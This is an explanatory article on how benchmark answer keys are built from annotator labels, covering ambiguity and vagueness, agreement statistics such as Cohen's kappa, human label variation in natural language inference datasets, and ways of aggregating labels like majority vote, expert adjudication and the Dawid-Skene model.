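# Grading AI systems when the correct answer depends on the reader's interpretation

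## What a gold label is and how one person's reading gets into it

A gold label, or key, is the stored answer that graders compare with an AI system's output. That output might be an answer to an exam question, a decision about whether a comment is abusive, or a judgment about whether one statement follows from another. Researchers usually create the keys in advance by assembling a set of items (questions, texts or tasks), paying annotators to label them, and storing one answer for each. A benchmark is a set of items and keys, together with a rule for turning a system's answers into a score. Developers also use labelled items to train systems.

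Researchers often call these keys "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it could mean information measured directly at ground level instead of inferred from distant instruments. The meaning of a sentence can't be measured directly in this way, because somebody has to read the sentence, and two competent people can read it differently.

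In natural language inference, an annotator decides whether a claim follows from a premise, contradicts it, or is left undecided by it. For example, the premise might be "I saw the man with the telescope" and the claim "I had a telescope". If "with the telescope" describes how I saw the man, the claim follows. If it describes the man, the claim is undecided, because I may or may not have had a telescope too. If six of ten annotators choose "follows", four choose "undecided", and the dataset's makers store "follows", a system that answers "undecided" loses the point even though its answer is correct on a valid reading.

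The telescope item is ambiguous because it gives too little information to settle which of several distinct meanings the speaker intended. Vagueness is a different problem, in which the meaning is clear but the boundary of the category is not. People may share an understanding of the word "toxic" and still disagree about where rudeness ends and toxicity begins. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* also treats the two as distinct, though writers often discuss them together. One more sentence ("He had it slung over his shoulder") would settle the telescope item, but more detail about a rude comment may not clarify the boundary of "toxic", so somebody has to draw a line. Either problem can produce label variation, which means differences between annotators' labels that do not come from mistakes.

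### From the writer's desk to the score

The choice of a reading often begins before any annotator sees the item. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, then wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. They therefore wrote each sentence to fit a label they had already been given. A worker who writes "I had a telescope" in the "definitely true" box has already decided who held the telescope, and the dataset records that decision but not the reason for it.

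Nobody checked that decision for most pairs. Bowman and colleagues sent about 10% of the pairs, including every test item, to four more annotators. The other labels, nearly all in the training data, rest on the writer's judgment alone. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, described it as standard practice for the vast majority of examples, often more than 90%, to be seen by only one annotator.

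The rules of the task can fix a reading for thousands of items at once. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same event. The team wanted one correct label for every pair, so it needed one rule for all of them, and either choice had odd results. Without the assumption of a shared event, almost only sweeping universal statements produce contradictions. With it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences to a single photographed scene, which made the shared event a natural assumption. That convention is sensible, but a reader who sees only the boat sentences can't infer it from them.

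Written guidelines have the same effect, sometimes contrary to the plain meaning of a text. Aroyo and Welty cite a 2002 annotation project whose rules treated geographic relations as static. Under those rules, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as locating her in the capital.

Annotators usually face a forced choice, in which they must pick exactly one option, so someone who notices both telescope readings cannot record that. Annotators also have to interpret the question itself. Aroyo and Welty asked medical experts and lay workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence stated that a physician had been the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts marked a causal relation because they knew that one exists. The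 lay workers, who tended to read more literally, marked none. The experts seem to have been answering "is this true?" and the lay workers "does this sentence state it?", and nobody can tell from a label alone which question an annotator answered.

When an item has several labels, the dataset's makers use a rule to combine them into one, which is called aggregation. In SNLI, an answer became the gold label if at least three of five people chose it. About 2% of the validated pairs had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of training and evaluation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes the same procedure for *MultiNLI*, a later collection that covers more genres. All five people agreed on only 58% of the validated SNLI pairs, and in 6.8% the majority overruled the person who had written the sentence. Some of those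 writers surely made mistakes, but others may have meant something the majority did not see, and the published label does not distinguish between the two.

Scoring removes any remaining trace of the annotators' split. The usual rule gives one point for matching the key and none for any other answer, so the telescope item counts as much as an item on which all ten annotators agreed.

A similar loss occurs when people compare outputs instead of labelling texts. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rewrite "I saw the man with the telescope" for a child. One reply is "I looked through a telescope and saw the man", and another is "I saw a man who was carrying a telescope". An annotator's preference may depend entirely on how they read the original. Developers collect many of these choices as preference data and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs to guide the training of another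 model. The data include the preferred and rejected replies but not the annotator's reading, which is hidden context, meaning an unrecorded factor that affected the choice.

### What agreement statistics measure

Dataset makers know that annotators differ, and they commonly report a figure for how much. The simplest is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. That share flatters them, since two people who label at random will agree fairly often. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, known as Cohen's kappa:

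κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

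| | B: statement | B: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: statement | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: request | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 50 of the 100 utterances, so Aₒ is 0.70. Annotator A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40% of the time, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the utterances. Both would choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Aₑ is therefore 0.54, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. This means the annotators achieved about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

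Correcting for chance can give a low score to annotators who agree on most items. If two annotators each label 95% of the utterances as statements, chance alone yields 90.5% agreement, so a pair who agree on 90% score below zero. James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, and warns against fixed thresholds for a "good" value.

A low kappa can come from careful annotators who read an item differently or from annotators who guess, because the formula takes only labels as input and both groups can produce the same labels. The ten telescope annotators read attentively, yet only 21 of their 45 pairs agree. That is 47%, slightly below the 50% expected on average if each annotator had flipped a fair coin to choose between "follows" and "undecided".

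In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave each ambiguous inference item to nine crowdworkers and asked each worker for a single label. Their agreement was 0.12 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The workers then judged which candidate interpretations of the ambiguous sentence were possible, and on average 93.7% of workers accepted every true one. Finally, they labelled the items again with the ambiguous sentence rewritten to fit one reading at a time, and agreement rose to 0.67. For example, one item paired the premise "John and Anna are married" with the claim that they are not a couple. At first, five workers labelled the claim undecided and four labelled it a contradiction. When the premise was rewritten to say that the two are married *to each other*, all nine chose contradiction.

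Rewording the items would not have removed disagreement caused by carelessness. The experiment has limits, though. Liu and colleagues selected items for their ambiguity, so the figures do not show how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity. The workers had also considered the possible readings before they labelled the rewrites. Some annotators are careless. Bowman and colleagues found random guessing in an early batch of their validation work and afterwards restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. Kappa alone does not show why agreement is low. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations and inconsistent annotators as possible causes.

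High agreement doesn't show that a key is correct, either. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If the telescope annotators followed a rule that "with" always attaches to the verb, they would almost always agree, but the sentence would be just as ambiguous.

### How the single true label came into question

From the mid-1990s, kappa-like statistics became the standard check on annotation in computational linguistics. Their use came with the assumption that good data are data on which people agree. Aroyo and Welty disputed that assumption in 2015, listing seven "myths" of annotation that began with the belief that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is therefore bad. Their evidence came largely from medical texts. For instance, annotators disagreed over whether a sentence about gadolinium agents and a disease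 in kidney patients expressed a cause or a side effect, and neither experts nor lay workers could reliably tell. Aroyo and Welty proposed collecting many judgments per sentence and treating the spread as information about how clear the sentence is.

They also maintained that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which is a stronger claim than their data require. Whoever said "I saw the man with the telescope" presumably had one meaning in mind, but readers can't tell from the text whether the speaker or the man had the telescope.

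Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, made a more limited case, accepting a single label where people largely agree, such as on whether a picture contains a bird. Where they don't, she argued, assuming one correct label affects the data, the models that learn from it and the evaluation of those models. She preferred the term "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, and she distinguished variation from errors such as slips of attention. She noted that even researchers who devised ways to learn from variation mostly still tested their systems against single labels.

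Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, named the alternative perspectivism and extended it beyond language. They cite a radiology study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and no expert agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. They distinguish two forms of perspectivism. In the weak form, dataset makers should gather many judgments per item but may then reduce these to one label by a vote or a discussion. In the strong form, they keep the differing judgments through training or testing. A weak perspectivist could collect all ten telescope labels and still publish "follows". A strong perspectivist would keep the split, for example as a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer (0.6 for "follows" and 0.4 for "undecided").

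Even the soft label does not record how each person read the sentence. The same 0.6 could come from ten people who all read it the same way but were unsure what counts as "following". *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, found that researchers modeling disagreement have neglected its sources in the text and the task, compared with differences between annotators. But ten people with the same background and opinions could still produce the telescope split.

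There are also good reasons to want a single reading. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes a distinction between descriptive annotation, which invites annotators' own views, and prescriptive annotation, which trains them to apply one stated view. A company that enforces a policy on abusive comments needs prescriptive labels, and it states in its guidelines which interpretation the labels express. But the answer key for the telescope item depends on a choice of interpretation that no one stated and perhaps no one noticed making.

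For benchmarks, we need to know how much these hidden readings change the ability a score appears to measure, and whether they can change which of two systems looks better. For preference data, we need to know what a model learns to favour when annotators had different readings in mind but only their choices were recorded.

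## Telling a second valid reading from a mistake

Six of the ten annotators who labeled the telescope example chose "follows" and four chose "undecided". The four may have taken "with the telescope" to describe the man, in which case the sentence's ambiguity caused the split. But other explanations also fit these labels. Perhaps the instructions did not say what to do on noticing two meanings, so some people picked the likelier one and others chose "undecided". The four may be cautious people who rarely accept that one sentence follows from another. Or they may have answered without reading the item carefully.

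Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator, and ask whether each cause is systematic or random. Different causes should have different effects. A slip should not recur when the same person labels the item again, while a cautious habit should show up in that person's other labels. Clearer instructions should reduce disagreement caused by the task, and rewording should reduce disagreement caused by the sentence, as it did when Liu and colleagues rewrote ambiguous premises so that each version fit only one reading. Causes can also combine, since a text may be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another.

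### One peak or two

If disagreement is only noise around a true answer, judgments should cluster around that answer as more are collected. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets. They had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a slider from −50 (the claim is definitely false) through 0 (it may or may not be true) to 50 (definitely true). They dropped 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who supplied too few usable ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings because some people use the ends of a slider more freely than others.

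For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, whose mean represented the presumed true answer. The other was a mixture of one or more bell curves, with the number depending on the ratings. They then compared how probable the ten held-out ratings were under each model. Testing on held-out ratings matters because extra curves will nearly always fit the original ratings more closely, but they predict new ratings better only if other people's ratings split in the same places.

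On the telescope item, six people might put the slider near 50 and four near 0. A single curve fitted to their answers would have its mean near 30, where nobody put the slider.

Most pairs needed only one peak, but in 20% of pairs a second peak had more than a fifth of the weight. When the mixture used extra curves, it generally predicted the unseen ratings better than a single curve did. For example, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

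Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree because sentences shown in isolation leave too much to the imagination. They collected ratings at three levels of context, showing workers two words, two sentences containing those words, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Tiredness from reading long paragraphs could explain some of the increase, but it should scatter ratings rather than gather them into separate peaks. The multi-peak model's advantage also grew from words to sentences, then levelled off. Context seems to help only when it addresses the point in doubt.

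A second peak shows that a split is reproducible, but one of the groups may still have misread the sentence, because many people can share a misunderstanding.

### A hundred labels for each item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual forced choice and built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items came from SNLI and MultiNLI, where the team picked ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The rest came from a dataset in which annotators choose the likelier of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

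The new majority label differed from the stored key on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. The team had selected items with low agreement, so these percentages are not error rates for the two datasets. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the development sets the items came from.

Some splits nearly disappeared when 100 new annotators labeled the same items, while others persisted. One SNLI item pairs a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones with the claim that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose "follows", which became the key, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "undecided". Another item pairs a description of a person gliding under a huge parachute with the claim that the person is falling to safety, and the new annotators split 50 to 50. Both items had started with a vote of three to two, so nobody could have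 distinguished the two cases using only the original five labels.

To see whether the splits would recur, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of workers label 200 items from each source again, with 100 new labels per item. They compared the two groups' answers using a distance that runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1. The average distance was between 0.04 and 0.07, whereas giving every answer an equal share would have produced a distance of at least 0.30. The division of opinion was therefore quite stable, but the majority answer was less so, differing between the two groups on 14% of the MultiNLI items.

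### Asking why people chose a label

Label counts don't show what annotators were thinking. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 ChaosNLI items and 60 further items without a majority label, looking for features that could have made annotators disagree. They identified ten categories and grouped them under sentence meaning, gaps in the guidelines and annotator behaviour.

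In one of their examples, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough, and says that about 40,000 people squeezed in. Five annotators judged whether it follows that the place doesn't hold many people. Three thought it did, and two saw a contradiction. They presumably understood "many" in the same way but disagreed about how large a number counts as "many", which makes this a case of vagueness.

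Gaps in the guidelines produced other disputes. Some claims in the data are questions, which are neither true nor false, and annotators had no rule for labeling them. Annotators also tended to accept claims that added a minor detail. For example, one premise gives the share of a company's hospital beds that are empty, and the claim repeats the figure but attributes it to a report. The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 annotators chose "follows", which is wrong on a strict view of inference. The original five annotators had split three to two on this item, so collecting more votes hid the problem.

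The most common category, at 29% of the items in the main round, covered conclusions that are likely but not certain. In one item, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. The annotators may all have thought that Sir James probably agreed, and differed only over whether "probably" is enough for "follows". Jiang and de Marneffe contrast this with items where the answer depends on which person or time a sentence refers to. There, each annotator may be certain of their answer but have a different person or time in mind. Both kinds of item can produce the same percentages of annotators choosing each answer.

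These categories record what two linguists thought might have caused the disagreement. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to write down their reasons as they labelled, then sorted those reasons into the same taxonomy. Agreement with the linguists' earlier analysis was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30). In about 13% of the data, annotators had given the same label for different reasons. Reasons guessed afterwards, even by an expert, are therefore weak evidence of why a particular annotator chose a label.

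Annotators in that project could choose several labels at once, but they chose only one in 83% of their responses, according to *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023). Much of the variation was therefore between people who each gave a clear answer. The telescope item could easily work the same way, since someone who sees only one meaning has no reason to choose a second label.

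### Difficulty as a cause

Some texts divide people because they are hard to process. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied how people connect two neighbouring sentences when no word such as "because" or "whereas" marks the link. Crowdworkers picked a connecting word to insert between the sentences, and the word stood for a relation such as cause or contrast. The team took 100 items that the same three workers had labelled and assigned a likely cause to each of the 300 labels:

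| Outcome or likely cause | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Agreed with at least one other worker | 35% |
| Ambiguity in the text | 31% |
| Cognitive demands | 15% |
| Annotation error | 11% |
| Task design | 8% |

In one ambiguous item, a man lowers a window and heavy rain is falling. One worker linked the sentences with "although it was raining" and another with "while it was raining", and both readings are reasonable. In a cognitively demanding item, the sentences contrast how an event affected two people, but the second sentence begins with "After what happened". One worker seems to have relied on the word "after" and chosen a relation of time rather than contrast.

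Yung and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this task often comes from cognitive complexity rather than ideology, and note that earlier research had not linked such disagreement to annotators' demographics. This seems right when the task is compared with others such as judging hate speech. But in their count, ambiguity was twice as common as cognitive difficulty. The count also depends on the researchers' judgment of what each annotator was thinking.

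They found another clue in how predictable each worker's labels were. A model trained to predict these labels learned that one worker favoured comparisons and another favoured causes. It was much less accurate for two workers who often chose "no relation", apparently because they used that answer when an item confused them. A preference that holds across many items is easier to defend as a way of reading than a label someone chooses when confused.

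### Letting annotators withdraw their own labels

An annotator who misread a sentence may recognise the mistake later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to identify labelling errors. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 ChaosNLI items, giving each item as many labels as they wished and writing a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it endorsed their own reason for it in this second round.

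In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the claim is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "follows", but a month later all four annotators, including that one, rejected the reason given. Another chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator also rejected their own reason later, but two of the other three accepted it. "Contradiction" is therefore an error if the annotator who chose it decides, but a valid label if a majority of the other annotators decides.

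| Labels counted | Distinct labels on the 500 items | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 0.35 |
| Endorsed later by someone who gave them | 749 | 0.50 |
| Endorsed by at least two of the other three annotators | 642 | 0.69 |

The authors themselves judged 129 of the 878 labels (15%) to be errors. After the team removed those errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so both mistakes and defensible disagreement were common in this dataset. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the items came from a collection that Nie and colleagues had chosen for low agreement.

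The rise in agreement is less impressive than it looks, because removing the labels that other people reject is bound to leave labels that people agree on. The annotators also reviewed their own reasons alongside their colleagues', so some may have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation was better written. Others may have kept a weak reason because they recognised it as their own.

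A label's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had chosen them. The annotators who had assigned the 100 least popular labels later judged only 35 of them to be errors. Deleting rare labels to clean up the data would have removed many that their annotators still considered valid.

### The same person, twice

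A more direct check is to have annotators relabel the same items. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, did this for four language tasks and found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time.

Two people with identical views and habits would behave like one person labelling twice, so on these tasks they would still disagree on about a quarter of the items. Only disagreement above that baseline is evidence of a difference between the people. But a changed label isn't always a mistake, because someone could read the telescope sentence one way in March and the other way in May and be right both times.

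How consistently an expert repeats their own judgments depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin documents and repeated more than 99% of the decisions when the same wording reappeared weeks or months later. The expert treats that figure as an upper limit because repeated formulas are the easiest to mark consistently. In a more interpretive task, described in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named each segment's function in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different names. With only one reader, we can't tell how common this pattern is, but it suggests that an expert can be more consistent on some parts of a task than on others.

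Two annotators can agree with each other more than with their own earlier ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between either annotator's old and new scores. The researchers had included many texts on which the first scores were far apart, so some convergence was likely by chance alone. Even so, fixed differences in outlook can't explain all of the original gap between the two annotators.

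Consistency also has limits as evidence that a reading is valid. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared people and a language model that each scored 50 research papers twice. The model repeated its scores more closely than the people did, but according to the study, a model can reproduce the same bias every time. A person can likewise consistently misapply a guideline.

Few researchers run these checks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported measuring whether annotators agreed with themselves.

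### When each annotator has their own truth

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these causes into one statistical model. They borrowed it from survey research, which treats a person's answer as a true value plus error. For annotator *i* labelling item *j* on occasion *t*, the tendency to give the correct label is:

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendencies and σᵢⱼₜ is the effect of temporary circumstances such as tiredness. Another function converts the total into a probability. To allow for several valid readings, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how annotator i interprets item j. An annotator who always takes "with the telescope" to describe the man then has a different true label from one who takes it to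 describe the seeing.

They applied the model to the 500 VariErr items under two definitions of error. Under the shared definition, each item had one true label, the one whose reasons won the most approval in the second round, and any other label was an error. Errors then varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). Under the individual definition, a label was an error only if the annotator later rejected their own reason for it. The standard deviation between items then fell to 0.05, and the one between annotators rose to 1.19. So with the same labels, a researcher would attribute errors mainly to the items under the shared definition and to the annotators under the individual one.

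The effect of ambiguity also reversed. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error under the shared definition, but about a third lower odds under the individual one. Chew and colleagues infer that annotators find their own answers to ambiguous items coherent even when other people disagree. They may well be right, but the way they measured ambiguity partly produces this result. They called an item ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one of its labels valid. The shared definition allows only one true label, so at least one of those labels must count as an error. An annotator who stands by an unusual label also helps make the item count as ambiguous, which lowers the odds of error for ambiguous items under the individual definition.

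Chew and colleagues modelled who approved of whose reasons to decide which definition suits the dataset. The standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items, 0.48 between particular pairs of writer and judge, and 0.13 between writers. They conclude that individual truths describe the data better than a shared one.

A mixed verdict would fit these numbers better. By their own test, individual truths would require much more variation between writers and between pairs than between items, and they found less. The largest figure reflects how strict each judge was, and a strict judge may read the sentence the same way as a lenient one but demand a better explanation. There were also only four annotators, and none of them labelled the items afresh, so the study could not observe momentary lapses directly. It used two definitions of an error as a substitute for two occasions. Chew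 and colleagues themselves warn that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

### Whether models can find the second reading

If a language model could reliably list the valid readings of an item, dataset makers could find ambiguous items before paying anyone to label them. Liu and colleagues built an early test of this ability from AmbiEnt, their collection of 1,645 ambiguous items. They asked models to rewrite an ambiguous sentence to make each of its meanings clear. For the telescope sentence, a good answer has one version in which I used the telescope and one in which the man had it. Crowdworkers judged 32% of GPT-4's rewrites correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

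GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind current systems, so the 32% is a historical baseline. Even GPT-4 did better at a related task. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave it the VariErr reasons, so it did not have to find the alternative reading itself, and asked how likely each reason was to make sense for its label. Of the 100 labels it scored lowest, 46 were errors. A random 100 would include about 15 errors, and the bottom 100 in a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments included 47. Over the full ranking, GPT-4 still did much worse than the annotators.

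A model's low confidence is not a reliable sign that people disagree about an item. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared several measures of an item's difficulty, including annotator disagreement and model confidence, across 29 models and three datasets. The measures were correlated, but the relationships were not linear or even consistently in one direction. A model can be unsure about a clear sentence or confident about one of two readings, so checking its confidence takes less work than asking it to state the meanings but can't replace it.

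### When "valid disagreement" excuses poor work

A team with careless annotators and vague instructions could present the resulting inconsistent labels as a range of perspectives. This is a serious risk because careless annotators are common. When Nie and colleagues recruited workers for the inference part of ChaosNLI, 40% failed an entry test of five easy items. The team later blocked 14% for poor performance on further easy items mixed in with the real ones throughout the work. Without this screening, many of those workers' labels would have entered the data and looked like differences in interpretation.

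Screening could also exclude people who read in unusual ways. Nie and colleagues reduced that risk by testing workers only on items where more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Repeated failures on those items are hard to explain as unusual readings.

Working conditions can also affect how often annotators agree. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 when annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and a kappa 33 points lower when they labelled it more than a day apart. The gaps grew in later batches, and the study suggests that pressure from the university calendar was responsible. This is a correlation, and a kappa of 0.98 is high enough for sentiment labels that the annotators may have conferred. Either way, a drop in agreement that follows the academic calendar is unlikely to reflect a difference in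 perspective.

The objection therefore has to be answered separately for each dataset, and general findings about human variation can't do that. Suppose the four people who chose "undecided" on the telescope item do well on easy items, explain that the man may have had the telescope, and still say so a month later. Suppose they also switch to "follows" when the sentence is changed to "I used a telescope to see the man". Carelessness would then be a very unlikely explanation. If they can't give a reason, or if their answers change at random, the dataset's makers have no grounds for calling the label a second reading. There is even less evidence when people only choose between two chatbot replies, because they give no reasons that could be checked.

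Collecting such evidence takes a lot of time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 160 hours across all annotators for 500 items. Few teams could do this for hundreds of thousands of items, but teams could check a random sample of the disputed ones and publish the share of labels that survived.

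## How several annotators' answers become one key

Most dataset makers combine annotators' labels without having the annotators' reasons. If an item is ambiguous, the rule for combining labels also determines which reading the key is based on, often without anyone looking at the item again.

### Majority vote

Majority voting returns the most common label, which is "follows" for the telescope item. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes majority voting as the most common rule, especially for large datasets.

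Majority voting works well against careless errors. If three annotators each label 80% of clear items correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five annotators, it is right 94% of the time.

Adding annotators helps much less with the telescope sentence. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would choose "follows". A panel of three would return "undecided" about 35% of the time, so the key depends partly on which annotators happened to be on the panel. A panel of 101 would return "follows" nearly every time, but that only shows which reading is more popular, and the speaker may have meant the other one.

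### Whose judgments lose the vote

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well majority labels represented individual annotators in eight labelling tasks from three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For each annotator, they calculated Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels on the same items. For joy, the scores were roughly similar, as they would be if everyone were outvoted about equally often. But for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and more than 450 of the 1,481 sentiment annotators also agreed very little with the majority. The scores probably overstate how well the majority labels represented each annotator, since that person's own label helped to form the majority.

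Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of those annotators may have done poor work, so they compared social groups within the sentiment dataset. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, but differences by gender and political affiliation were not. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), so race explains little of who gets outvoted here. The reported test also implies about 2,390 annotators, more than the dataset contains, which is a reason to doubt the significance level.

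*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models of different groups' safety judgments with a model of the majority vote. Women and white annotators were among the groups more closely aligned with the majority, and each was the largest group in its category. A majority vote tends to reproduce the views of whichever group supplied the most annotators.

When a category is vague, the majority vote also decides where its boundary falls. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments were sexist. The annotators split two to one on 34.1% of the comments. All nine scored at least 95% on hidden test items, yet individual annotators called anywhere from 32% to 55% of comments sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest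 that the annotators had different thresholds, which the test items could not reveal because they were all clear cases.

The gap was widest in the Moroccan group. Of the comments set aside for testing AI systems, two annotators each labelled 53% to 54% as sexist, and the third labelled 35%. In a panel of three, one person's vote affects the result only when the other two disagree. Two people with similar thresholds will rarely disagree about a borderline comment, so they largely decide which comments count as sexist.

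Bazaid and Zubiaga also examined 245 comments that AI systems had misclassified according to the key. Nineteen made derogatory generalisations about women but had "not sexist" as their key, and on 14 of those, one annotator had voted "sexist". One person sorted the comments, and all of them were misclassified, so 14 out of 19 can't be taken as the rate for the whole dataset. Three annotators also can't represent the views of a country. But a researcher who had only the keys could not have found those 14 dissenting votes.

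### Expert adjudication

In adjudication, an expert reviews the items annotators disagree on and chooses the key. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that this method is sometimes used for smaller datasets and that the expert is often one of the study's authors. The expert can keep a correct label that only one annotator chose, but can also replace a reading that most annotators share with one that few of them hold. In Aroyo and Welty's hemophilia example, a medical adjudicator would probably have marked the causal relation that lay workers did not find in the sentence.

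The expert is also limited to the available labels. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, compared how trained annotators and crowdworkers chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. In 19% of cases for the verb "meet", the trained annotator chose "fill or meet a want or need", while the largest group of crowdworkers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary no longer listed the crowdworkers' sense. An adjudicator would have had to rule on a distinction that the dictionary's editors apparently later abandoned.

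### Dawid and Skene's model

Voting gives every annotator equal weight, while adjudication lets one person decide. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed estimating annotators' weights from their labels. They worked with patient records, where doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

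Their model takes a list of who gave which label to which item. It returns a probability for each possible key and a confusion matrix for each annotator. Each matrix has a row for every possible correct answer and a column for every label. Each cell holds the probability that the annotator gives that label when that answer is correct.

Anyone who knew the correct answers could count each annotator's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the likeliest answers. At the start nobody knows either, so the algorithm begins with a guess and alternates between two steps:

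1. Treat the current estimates of the correct answers as true. Count how often each annotator gave each label to items with each correct answer, which yields the confusion matrices. Also calculate what share of items has each correct answer.
2. Treat those matrices and shares as true, and use them to recalculate the probability of every possible answer for every item.

For an item with labels l₁, l₂ and so on from annotators 1, 2 and so on, the second step uses Bayes' theorem:

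P(c) ∝ p(c) × π₁(c, l₁) × π₂(c, l₂) × …

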